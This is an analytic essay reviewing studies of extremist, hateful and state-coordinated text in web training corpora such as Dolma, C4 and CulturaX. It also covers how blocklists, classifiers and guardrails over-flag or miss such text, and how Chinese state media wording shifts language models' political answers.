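Concern about hateful text in web corpora predates Dolma. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's late-2020 crawl. The simplest, which looked for three or more phrases from a list of hateful terms, flagged 6.38 per cent of pages. HateSonar, a classifier trained on posts from forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02 per cent, and DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media, flagged 5.24 per cent.

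The three percentages are similar, but the detectors often flagged different pages. The phrase list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The similar percentages are therefore poor evidence that any of the detectors measured hate speech accurately.

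These rates are about a hundred times the 1 in 2,000 that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma. Part of the gap must come from Dolma's cleaning, and part from human review of the flagged Dolma documents, since Luccioni and Viviano counted every page that a detector flagged. In addition, their detectors identified hate speech, which is a different category from extremism. Even Llama, the least selective model in the Dolma audit, never flagged more than 0.7 per cent of the documents.

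Luccioni and Viviano's most useful result is that quality filters screen out sexual content far better than hate speech. They scored each page by how closely its language resembled high-quality text and sorted the pages into three equal groups. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98 per cent of the lowest group and 0.08 per cent of the highest. Of two hate-speech detectors, DELIMIT flagged 5.66 per cent of the lowest group and 5.77 per cent of the highest, while HateSonar flagged 5.09 and 3.47 per cent. A developer who wants hateful text out of a corpus therefore has to look for it specifically, because a well-written racist essay can pass a test of writing quality.

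A blocklist of words has the same weakness. In 2023 *The Washington Post* published an analysis of the websites in C4, the corpus that drops any page containing a listed "bad word". According to the reporters' account in Storybench, *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, researchers at the Allen Institute gave them a list of all 15.7 million domains in C4, which they ranked by the number of tokens each supplied.

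Stormfront, a white supremacist site, ranked 27,505th among the domains in C4 by amount of text, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*. It supplied more text than 99.8 per cent of the domains in the corpus. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004 per cent of the tokens. Soldaini and colleagues put C4 at 175 billion tokens, so the forum's share was about 70,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

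The pages from both sites had passed the word blocklist, presumably because their writers had avoided the listed words. The reporters also found 72,000 mentions of "swastika", but that number is less informative because histories of Nazism and guides to Hindu temples use the word too. The analysis put the hard-right news site Breitbart and the Russian state outlet RT among the top 200 sources, but news outlets with a strong political line raise different questions from a white supremacist forum.

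Some of this material may also be in Dolma, because Soldaini and colleagues included C4 in it after applying their own filters.

### Memorised text and lost sources

Extremist text in a corpus matters only if it affects the model. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that language models are good at memorising text word for word, and argue that even a small amount of extremist material could therefore reach users, including children.

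Memorisation is well established. Luccioni and Viviano cite work from 2020 in which Carlini and colleagues recovered individual training examples by querying a language model. But models memorise only part of their training data, and they are more likely to memorise passages that recur many times. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not test whether any model could reproduce the documents they found, or report how often those documents recur in Dolma, so on this point they are inferring from how models behave in general.

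The argument about lost sources has better support in the texts themselves. The journalist Sarah Posner, quoted in The Root's *Here's How AI is Feeding Your Friends Racist Propaganda*, points out that an offended reader can leave a toxic site, while automated collection takes in the page along with everything else. A visitor to Stormfront can also see which site they are on, but the extraction program discards the banner, the menu and often the usernames. In a few of the texts that Mattheis read, posts by several people ran together and looked like the work of one author.

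One text in the sample opens with Michelle Obama's upcoming trip to South Africa. The writer uses the trip to promote a book about the country after apartheid and to warn Americans against sweeping, imposed change. Mattheis classed the text as right-wing extremist, but it begins much like a newspaper column to a reader who doesn't know the author or the site. A model in training similarly lacks that context, so it learns the argument as one more thing that people write about South Africa.

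Nikolaev and Mattheis fear that models will slowly normalise extremist views by mentioning extremist writers and repeating their ideas without comment. Deleting extremist texts from the training data would prevent this for the deleted texts. Keeping the texts but labelling them as extremist might also prevent it, and this is the alternative they leave open.

### Whether one document in 2,000 matters

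One objection is that extremist text makes up only 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, of the corpus. If a model learns the proportions in its corpus, the other 99.95 per cent should outweigh it.

A model learns what tends to follow a particular context, so the influence of extremist text depends on its share of the documents on the same subject. For many subjects, that share is probably too small to matter. The web contains a huge amount of text about the Second World War, for example, and a few thousand neo-Nazi essays will hardly change what a model predicts about the date of the Normandy landings.

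Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of 5 billion discuss an obscure conspiracy theory, and believers wrote 6,000 of them. Those 6,000 make up only about one in 800,000 documents in the corpus, but 60 per cent of the documents that can teach the model about the theory. The figures are invented, but the situation is realistic, because believers write about such theories at length while most other people ignore them. Researchers call this kind of topic a data void.

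The objection therefore holds only for well-covered subjects. To find out how many subjects are neglected, someone would have to sort the extremist documents by topic and compare each group with everything else written on that topic. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not do this. Their overall rate shows that there is plenty of extremist text to find, but gives little indication of which questions it would affect.

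### Where extremism ends

The other objection is that removing extremist text requires deciding what counts as extremist, and there is no agreed boundary. *Toward Academic Consensus Definitions of Radicalism and Extremism*, a research note in a terrorism journal, describes the line between extremism and mainstream politics as unclear and notes that most countries have no legal definition. The UK Government states that most extremist material is legal.

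The British definition was contentious from the start. Humanists UK's *Extremists 'negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others'* (2024) welcomed some aspects of it but called other parts broad, vague and potentially arbitrary. The government had insisted that conservative views would not count as extremist. But according to Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs*, an internal Home Office report in November 2026 listed concerns about immigration, multiculturalism and changing social values among the characteristics of "Christian extremism". Millions of ordinary voters share those concerns, and a filter built on such a list would also remove much of their writing.

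Supporters of removal can reply that people disagree mainly about borderline cases. When Gemma applied the British definition and Schmid's, and GPT-4o mini rechecked the results, 150 texts met the first, 157 met the second, and 135 met both. This overlap between two quite differently worded definitions is some evidence of a common core, but it may also mean that the models apply a fixed notion of extremism largely regardless of the definition they are given. Nikolaev and Mattheis suspect something similar and propose to study the "operational" definitions that models use in practice. Mattheis also read ten texts for each definition and found that only five in each set were extremist or hateful.

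A better reply is to define narrower categories. Social media companies face a similar difficulty with borderline content, meaning posts that almost break their rules. Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*, conclude that no short definition could cover everything people call borderline. They suggest a closed list of content types, each with its own definition, with new types added only after consultation and independent oversight.

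Macdonald and Vaughan want clear definitions partly so that users have fair warning and can appeal. Warnings and appeals don't help a writer who never learns that a filter has dropped their page. But clear definitions also limit the discretion of whoever applies the rules, which matters at least as much for a corpus. A developer could publish a list of what the filter removes, such as incitement to violence and calls to strip a group of its rights, and outsiders could then check the filter against it.

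A narrow list would miss the text that Mattheis classed as "mainstreaming", though. Writers often word such texts to avoid breaking any rule. Rogers describes how humour and satire can hide a radical position and help it spread among people who would reject it if it were stated openly. Mainstreaming texts are the most likely in the audit to pass for ordinary opinion once their source is lost, so the argument from lost sources applies to them most strongly. They are also the hardest to remove without also removing ordinary opinion. Incitement is much easier to define and delete, but users are also much more likely to recognise it in an answer.

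## The case that filters silence the people they are meant to protect

Critics of filtering say that filters already remove a good deal of ordinary text along with hateful text, and that much of this ordinary text concerns the groups the filters are meant to protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) call the result "epistemic erasure" in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. In their account, a filter deletes mentions of marginalised people before pretraining, and a guardrail (a separate model that checks questions and answers while the main model is in use) then suppresses such mentions again.

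One example is a sentence from a review that praises two characters, a young lesbian whom the reviewer calls a "baby dyke" and a Black drag queen who seems to stand in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but human readers would have kept it. A model trained without such reviews can learn about lesbians and drag queens only from text that passes the filter. Users are unlikely to notice the gap, because the model's answers don't show what was removed.

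### How a filter comes to flag harmless text

C4's makers filtered it with the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. A false alarm in autocomplete does almost no harm, since the user can type the rest of the word, but in C4 it removes a whole document. "Sex" is on the list, so the filter removes pages on sex discrimination at work along with pornography. It also removes pages on which Black writers use a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

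Long documents are the most likely to be removed, because one listed word anywhere in a document is enough to exclude it. The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6 per cent, but it removed 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Google built the English vocabulary of T5, a model it trained on C4, from the filtered text, so T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

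A toxicity classifier has no list, but it can learn something close to one from its training comments. Suppose that one comment in ten is abusive, and that the word "gay" appears in 3 per cent of the abusive comments and 0.5 per cent of the others. Before it processes a comment, a simple classifier puts the odds of abuse at 1 to 9. The word is six times as common in abuse, so its presence multiplies the odds by six:

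1/9 × 3/0.5 = 6/9, which is a probability of 0.4.

With these made-up numbers, "My gay brother is a nurse" scores 0.4, the lenient cut-off for Dolma, if the other words are neutral. Larger classifiers weigh words in context and should make this mistake less often. But they learn from the same kind of labels, and Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which hate-speech classifiers reproduced the stereotypes of the people who labelled their data.

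### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the dropped documents and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, which held 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Among the identity terms the researchers measured, those for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with removal, ahead of terms for race and ethnicity.

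In a random sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", 22 and 36 per cent respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist dropped harmless pages about marriage and dating, but most of the sample was material that C4's makers wanted gone, and removing it may have helped. If most pages that mention lesbians are pornography, a model trained on all of them learns to misrepresent lesbians. The blocklist then reduces that misrepresentation, but also leaves the model with less text about lesbians.

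The evidence on dialect looks more damning at first. Dodge and colleagues sorted documents by dialect with a classifier that other researchers built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2 per cent of those labelled White-aligned.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check texts from C4 that the same classifier had put in that category. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9, where it was most confident. It had mislabelled lists of search terms and of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne's, so the 42 per cent partly reflects the removal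 of these pages.

The bias probably remains after this correction. Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", and found that every feature they tracked was rarer after the blocklist. They tested 16 other filtering approaches, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. But the blocklist cannot explain most of the shortfall. African American Language made up 0.11 per cent of C4 before the blocklist and 0.07 per cent after it, by the classifier's unreliable count. Either the crawl contained very little of it, or C4's earlier filters, which include a strict test for English, had already left very little.

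### Four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran the broadest test of the argument so far. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl and picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin, either with a word such as "woman" or "Guatemalan" or by naming a person whose details appear in Wikidata, a public database.

The study tested two word lists and two classifiers as filters. The word lists were Hatebase, which contains racist and misogynist slurs, and Shutterstock, also known as the C4 blocklist. The Dolma classifier was trained on comments labelled for toxicity, and HateBERT on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The study also tested three guardrails: MD-Judge, which came from an academic safety benchmark, Meta's Llama-Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Each guardrail received the sentence as a user message.

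The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
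| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The guardrails come from different organisations that define harm differently. Stranisci and colleagues take the guardrails' agreement as a sign that the problem goes beyond any one company's policy.

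The other three filters do not fit the pattern. Hatebase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups therefore goes further than its results. The guardrails also had lower flagging rates for some groups one might expect them to single out. MD-Judge flagged 23.8 per cent of mentions of non-binary people, a lower rate than for men. Llama-Guard flagged 7.5 per cent of mentions of Western Asia, a region that includes Syria, Iraq and Yemen, against 26.2 per cent for other regions combined.

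The guardrail experiment also does not directly test the claim about suppression. Guardrails are meant to screen conversations, and a sentence from an escort advertisement or a film review is an odd thing for a user to type. The experiment did not measure how often a guardrail blocks a transgender person's actual question, or the answer to it.

### What the selection of sentences does to the ratios

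The comparisons between groups use only the 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one filter had flagged. The 48.5 per cent therefore means that about half of the flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people contained a word on the blocklist. It is not the share of all web mentions of cisgender people that the blocklist would remove. Selecting sentences this way can create a difference between groups where none exists, as these invented numbers show.

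| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sentences that mention the group | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sentences that the blocklist flags | 200 | 200 |
| Sentences that only other filters flag | 50 | 200 |
| Sentences in the selected set | 250 | 400 |
| Blocklist rate across all sentences | 2% | 2% |
| Blocklist rate in the selected set | 80% | 50% |

The blocklist flags the two groups at the same rate, but in the selected set it appears to flag group A 1.6 times as often. This difference arises entirely because the other filters flag group B more often.

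The same thing can happen to a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail flags 40 per cent of the sentences that the blocklist flagged and 5 per cent of the rest, whichever group they mention. In the selected set, it would flag 33 per cent of group A's sentences and 22.5 per cent of group B's. The real gap for Llama-Guard is similar but somewhat larger.

Selection can hide a bias as well as create one. If the blocklist flagged 400 of group A's sentences and other filters alone flagged another 400, the blocklist's rate in the selected set would be 50 per cent for both groups, even though it flags group A twice as often overall. The published ratios therefore don't show how much more likely a mention of transgender people is to be removed from a corpus. A fair comparison would need the rates across all sentences, including those that no filter flagged.

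It is also unclear how strict the selection was. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100 per cent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3 per cent. A change of cut-off between two stages of the analysis might explain this mismatch, but until someone resolves it, the size of the distortion is unknown. The paper also gives a combined total of 308,308 sentences, but the flagged and unflagged sets it describes add up to 329,869.

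An earlier experiment avoids the problem, at least for women, because it did not restrict its samples to flagged text. Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples from the same crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of named people, and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
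| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier (pages linked on Reddit) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

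In the earlier experiment, the blocklist removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men. In the later study's selected sentences, it removed mentions of women only 1.3 times as often as mentions of men. The studies count different kinds of mention, so the comparison is rough, but the way the later study selected sentences may well have understated the gap. The earlier experiment has no separate figures for transgender people.

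The blocklist's effect is small in absolute terms: it would lower women's share of the named people from 21.5 to 21.2 per cent. The quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit would raise that share to 24.7 per cent, because it removed far more mentions of men. Nearly all of the imbalance comes from the web and from a database that lists more men than women.

An average can still hide a larger loss for a particular kind of person. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not one of the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier concede that such removals are not necessarily bad. Pornographic text may also account for some of the transgender result, since a sexual word list will flag any group that pornographic sites use as a category. Removing that text would still leave a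 model with less text about transgender people, but the lost text would be a poor source on their lives.

### The Central American figure

Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of Central American mentions, and the blocklist flagged 99.3 per cent. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues call Llama-Guard's excess the largest deviation in their audit. They suggest that such filtering could contribute to the geographical gaps other researchers have found in models' answers.

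A rate that close to 100 per cent is unlikely to reflect how people write about a region. News stories about a Honduran election or recipes for Salvadoran pupusas seldom contain a word for a sex act. Even among suspect sentences, Hatebase or Dolma should account for more of the flags, as they do for other regions. The pattern looks like the result of repetitive sexual text. A few pornographic pages with "Mexican" in hundreds of video titles could produce it, because the United Nations counts Mexico as part of Central America.

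The number of sentences does little to protect against this. Hatebase's rate of 0.2 per cent implies at least 400 or so, since one flag among fewer sentences would give a higher rate. But the confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent. If 400 sentences come from three pages, the study has in effect only three independent observations. The researchers allowed for clustering within documents when they measured agreement between systems. The same correction here would show whether the result holds, as would counting the pages and websites behind the figure or capping the number of sentences from each. Without one of these checks, the result is weak evidence that filters erase Central Americans.

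### Where filters, guardrails and people disagree

The systems do not share a notion of harm. Stranisci and colleagues measured how far they agreed with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but only 0.34 and 0.30, respectively, with Llama-Guard. The C4 blocklist scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama-Guard, while the other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Stranisci and colleagues infer that guardrails rely on the same crude word cues as a blocklist. Another possible explanation is that the blocklist and the guardrails both detect sexual content, while the remaining filters detect something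 else.

Classifiers built for nearly the same job also flag different sentences. In the earlier experiment, profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. By choosing a classifier, a developer therefore decides which groups lose text, probably without knowing it.

Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or roughly 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. About two-thirds of Llama-Guard's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is designed to detect. MD-Judge, however, labelled 2,948 of the sentences as toxicity or harmful portrayal. If those labels are correct, the filters miss harmful sentences as well as flagging acceptable ones.

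The researchers then had two linguistics undergraduates, interns on the team, each read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove them. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that guardrails had flagged.

Several things inflate these striking percentages or make them hard to interpret. The sample deliberately includes many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so it probably contains a smaller share of clear abuse, which several systems would flag at once, than flagged text in general. Annotators also weighed the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, which is different from judging whether it is toxic. The two annotators agreed on 85 per cent of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72 per cent by chance. That would happen if each voted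 to keep about five sentences in six. Annotators so inclined to keep text would reject most flags from any system, even one that flagged sentences at random.

Comparing how often the annotators kept flagged and unflagged sentences would settle the matter. If the rates were similar, the flags would be almost useless for predicting what people want removed, but if the annotators kept nearly all the unflagged sentences, the filters would be partly working.

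Annotators most often wanted to keep a sentence because it held practical information (76 cases). One such sentence, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, described how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. In another 54 cases, annotators wanted to preserve a political viewpoint. One of those sentences alleged that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. An expert on extremism might well class that claim as the "mainstreaming" of an extreme belief, so the annotators' verdict cannot simply be treated as correct.

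The annotators' verdicts were also inconsistent. They marked an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad to be kept, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but marked promotional text about webcam performers for removal because it objectified the performers. Judgments from two students can show that reasonable people dispute many of these flags, but a larger panel that included transgender people and sex workers could show more about which removals hurt them. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass.

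### Whose writing the filters remove

Text that mentions a group was not necessarily written by its members. A sentence about a transgender woman may come from that woman, a journalist, a pornographer or someone who hates her. Annotators cited first-person testimony as a reason to keep a sentence in only 16 of the 500 cases. Deleting the rest might omit a group from a model's answers, but to show that filters silence people, one has to look at who wrote the deleted text.

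Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined the quality classifier behind GPT-3, which favors text that resembles sources such as Wikipedia and does not screen for harm. OpenAI had not released the classifier, so the researchers built a replica and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

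Each effect is modest, but together they add up. Doubling the value of local homes goes with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score. One school might have 250 pupils in a county that is 80 per cent rural, where 15 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 pupils in a fully urban county, where 65 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Other things being equal, the fitted equation predicts that the second school will score 13 points higher. All the social factors together explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, so where a student lives poorly predicts any one newspaper's score.

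Subject and style affected the scores more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. That penalty affects testimony, since people usually describe their own lives in the first person. Gururangan and colleagues also found no difference in scores between news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy.

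*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, gives a more mixed picture. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to infer who ran each site and where, then tested ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. Personal sites fared better than organisations' sites, which is evidence against the claim that filters silence individuals in favour of institutions. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations', partly because company pages are short and repetitive.

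Topic again influenced the quality scores most. Classifiers trained on pages linked on Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news, so they scored correspondents' pages high and those of home inspectors and estate agents low. The filters removed slightly more pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages.

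Language filters penalised English pages from Asia, even after the analysis allowed for topic and length. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages had paragraphs in a second language, and on others the software had mistaken local names for foreign text. An English page from the library in Kisumu could be removed for the same reason if it quoted residents in Dholuo. This is the closest these studies come to showing that a filter excludes people because of how they speak, though the filter was checking the language of pages and not whether they were harmful.

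How much this matters depends on which filters developers still use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of a corpus, from blocklists and classifiers to hand-picked sources and unpublished "safety policies". They found no mention of any approach in the reports for ten systems, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. In their view, developers are generally moving away from filtering for harm before pretraining and towards measures applied afterwards. If they are right, blocklists now delete fewer people's words than they did when C4 was built, but outsiders cannot check this for the models that most people use.

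Removing a page from training data does not always wrong its writer. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather keep their work out, because of copyright or because nobody asked for their consent. Dropping their pages gives these writers what they wanted, though it may still leave the model with less information about the people those pages described.

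## The case that governments shape models through the text they publish

Other researchers worry more about governments than about extremist forums. A government that controls its country's media can publish every day, in several languages and free of charge, and it can stop critics from publishing. Its articles also pass most filters easily. A report on a party congress, for example, contains no slurs and reads like news, a style that quality classifiers tend to favour.

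*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of whether control of the media affects what models say about governments. It reports that about one document in 60 in a large Chinese corpus shares long stretches of wording with news that the Chinese state scripted or selected. For comparison, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about one document in 2,000 in an English corpus was extremist or hateful.

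The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" instead of "propaganda", which people often use as a political insult. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that appear to follow central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared documents by the runs of five words that they share. If no run repeats within a document, the measure is

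similarity = shared runs / √(runs in one document × runs in the other).

The cut-off for a match was a score of 0.2. An article with 100 runs and a web page with 400 reach that score if they have 40 in common, because 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. Two research assistants read samples of the pairs. Just above the cut-off, one judged that 85.6 per cent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8 per cent did.

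About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The rate was similar for documents about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. The text from which a model learns about Chinese politics in this corpus therefore contains official wording far more often than the overall rate suggests.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber the pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. However, they identified the matches by shared wording and the Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is still large.

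Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages were not full reprints, and many probably repeat stock phrases that officials have spread across the Chinese internet. A match therefore shows that official language reached a page, but not that a government published the page.

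### Phrases that models can finish

Unlike CulturaX, the training corpora of OpenAI and Anthropic are not open, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorised to find out whether they had learned from similar text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending could be turned into the real one by changing fewer than about 40% of the characters.

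Five models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases. They completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary web phrases. Some of the web phrases were disclaimers that sites attach to reprinted articles, and these disclaimers also appear word for word on many pages.

Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen, but Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the web phrases. They also tested the models on three-sentence passages from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers printed on the same day, and the models together reproduced 37 different passages.

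Some of those passages are better evidence than others. Several are telegrams of condolence from Xi, which follow a set form. In a report of a rocket launch, the second half largely repeats the first, so a model could copy from its prompt. But three models continued a 2015 report of an interest-rate cut with nearly the original wording and the correct new rates of 5.1 per cent for loans and 2.25 per cent for deposits, neither of which was in the prompt. The models had almost certainly learned from that report or a copy of it, though the copy could have been on any website.

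### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can memorise a slogan without giving different answers because of it. To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original corpus, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the state had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
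- general web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that matched state-coordinated news

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained each copy to answer questions using the same English data. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China. For each question, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the English training, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

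After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on unscripted state news or general web pages also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

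Waight and colleagues concede that pro-government text unsurprisingly produces pro-government answers. The contrast between the two kinds of news is more informative because both came from state-controlled outlets and covered similar events. The state's wording, and not only its choice of subject, seems to have affected the answers.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to commercial models. The scripted articles were the last Chinese text that Llama 2 learned from, and models are more likely to be influenced by recently added documents, as the researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*. The original corpus also contained little Chinese text to offset the influence of 6,400 articles. Repeating the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 did not remove the recency problem.

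The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. It appeared in English too. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China's government should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read the answers in pairs and chose the one more favourable to the government, leader or institution in question. One answer in each pair was translated so that both were in the same language and the assistants did not know which had been written in Chinese. They chose the Chinese answer 75.3 per cent of the time for 70 questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give,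 for 191 questions on other subjects.

A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer this often:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. For Russia and North Korea, which Chinese state media tend to cover favourably, the judges preferred the Chinese answer between 53.5 and 77.8 per cent of the time.

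These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much. A model that praised China slightly more in Chinese every time would score 100 per cent. The judges also did not assess which answer was more accurate, and an English answer could be unfair to China.

Models were also more favourable in Chinese when the questions came from real people. Waight and colleagues took 822 Chinese prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In their sample of political conversations from WildChat, half the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so any slant in those texts can reach readers who have never used a chatbot.

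### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control explains the gap, the same gap should appear for other governments. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the national language's speakers live, because most text in a language like Danish or Vietnamese comes from one country, while text in Arabic or Spanish reflects many governments. For each country, they asked about 134 questions in both English and the national language, then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

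Models tended to give more favourable answers about countries with less press freedom when asked in the national language than when asked in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

The researchers repeated the test with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, because English-language writers may be especially hard on authoritarian governments, which would make any other language look favourable by comparison. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese.

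The 70 per cent rule keeps the comparison clean, but it excludes Russia, Iran and every Arab state. The test therefore omits some of the governments with the greatest interest in foreign opinion.

Waight and colleagues collected most of their answers from commercial models between 2023 and early 2025. They have since repeated the main tests on models that were new when the paper appeared, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across 38 countries (presumably the original 37 and China), answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89. Differences in press freedom could therefore account statistically for about four-fifths of the variation between countries, but the correlation does not show what causes that variation.

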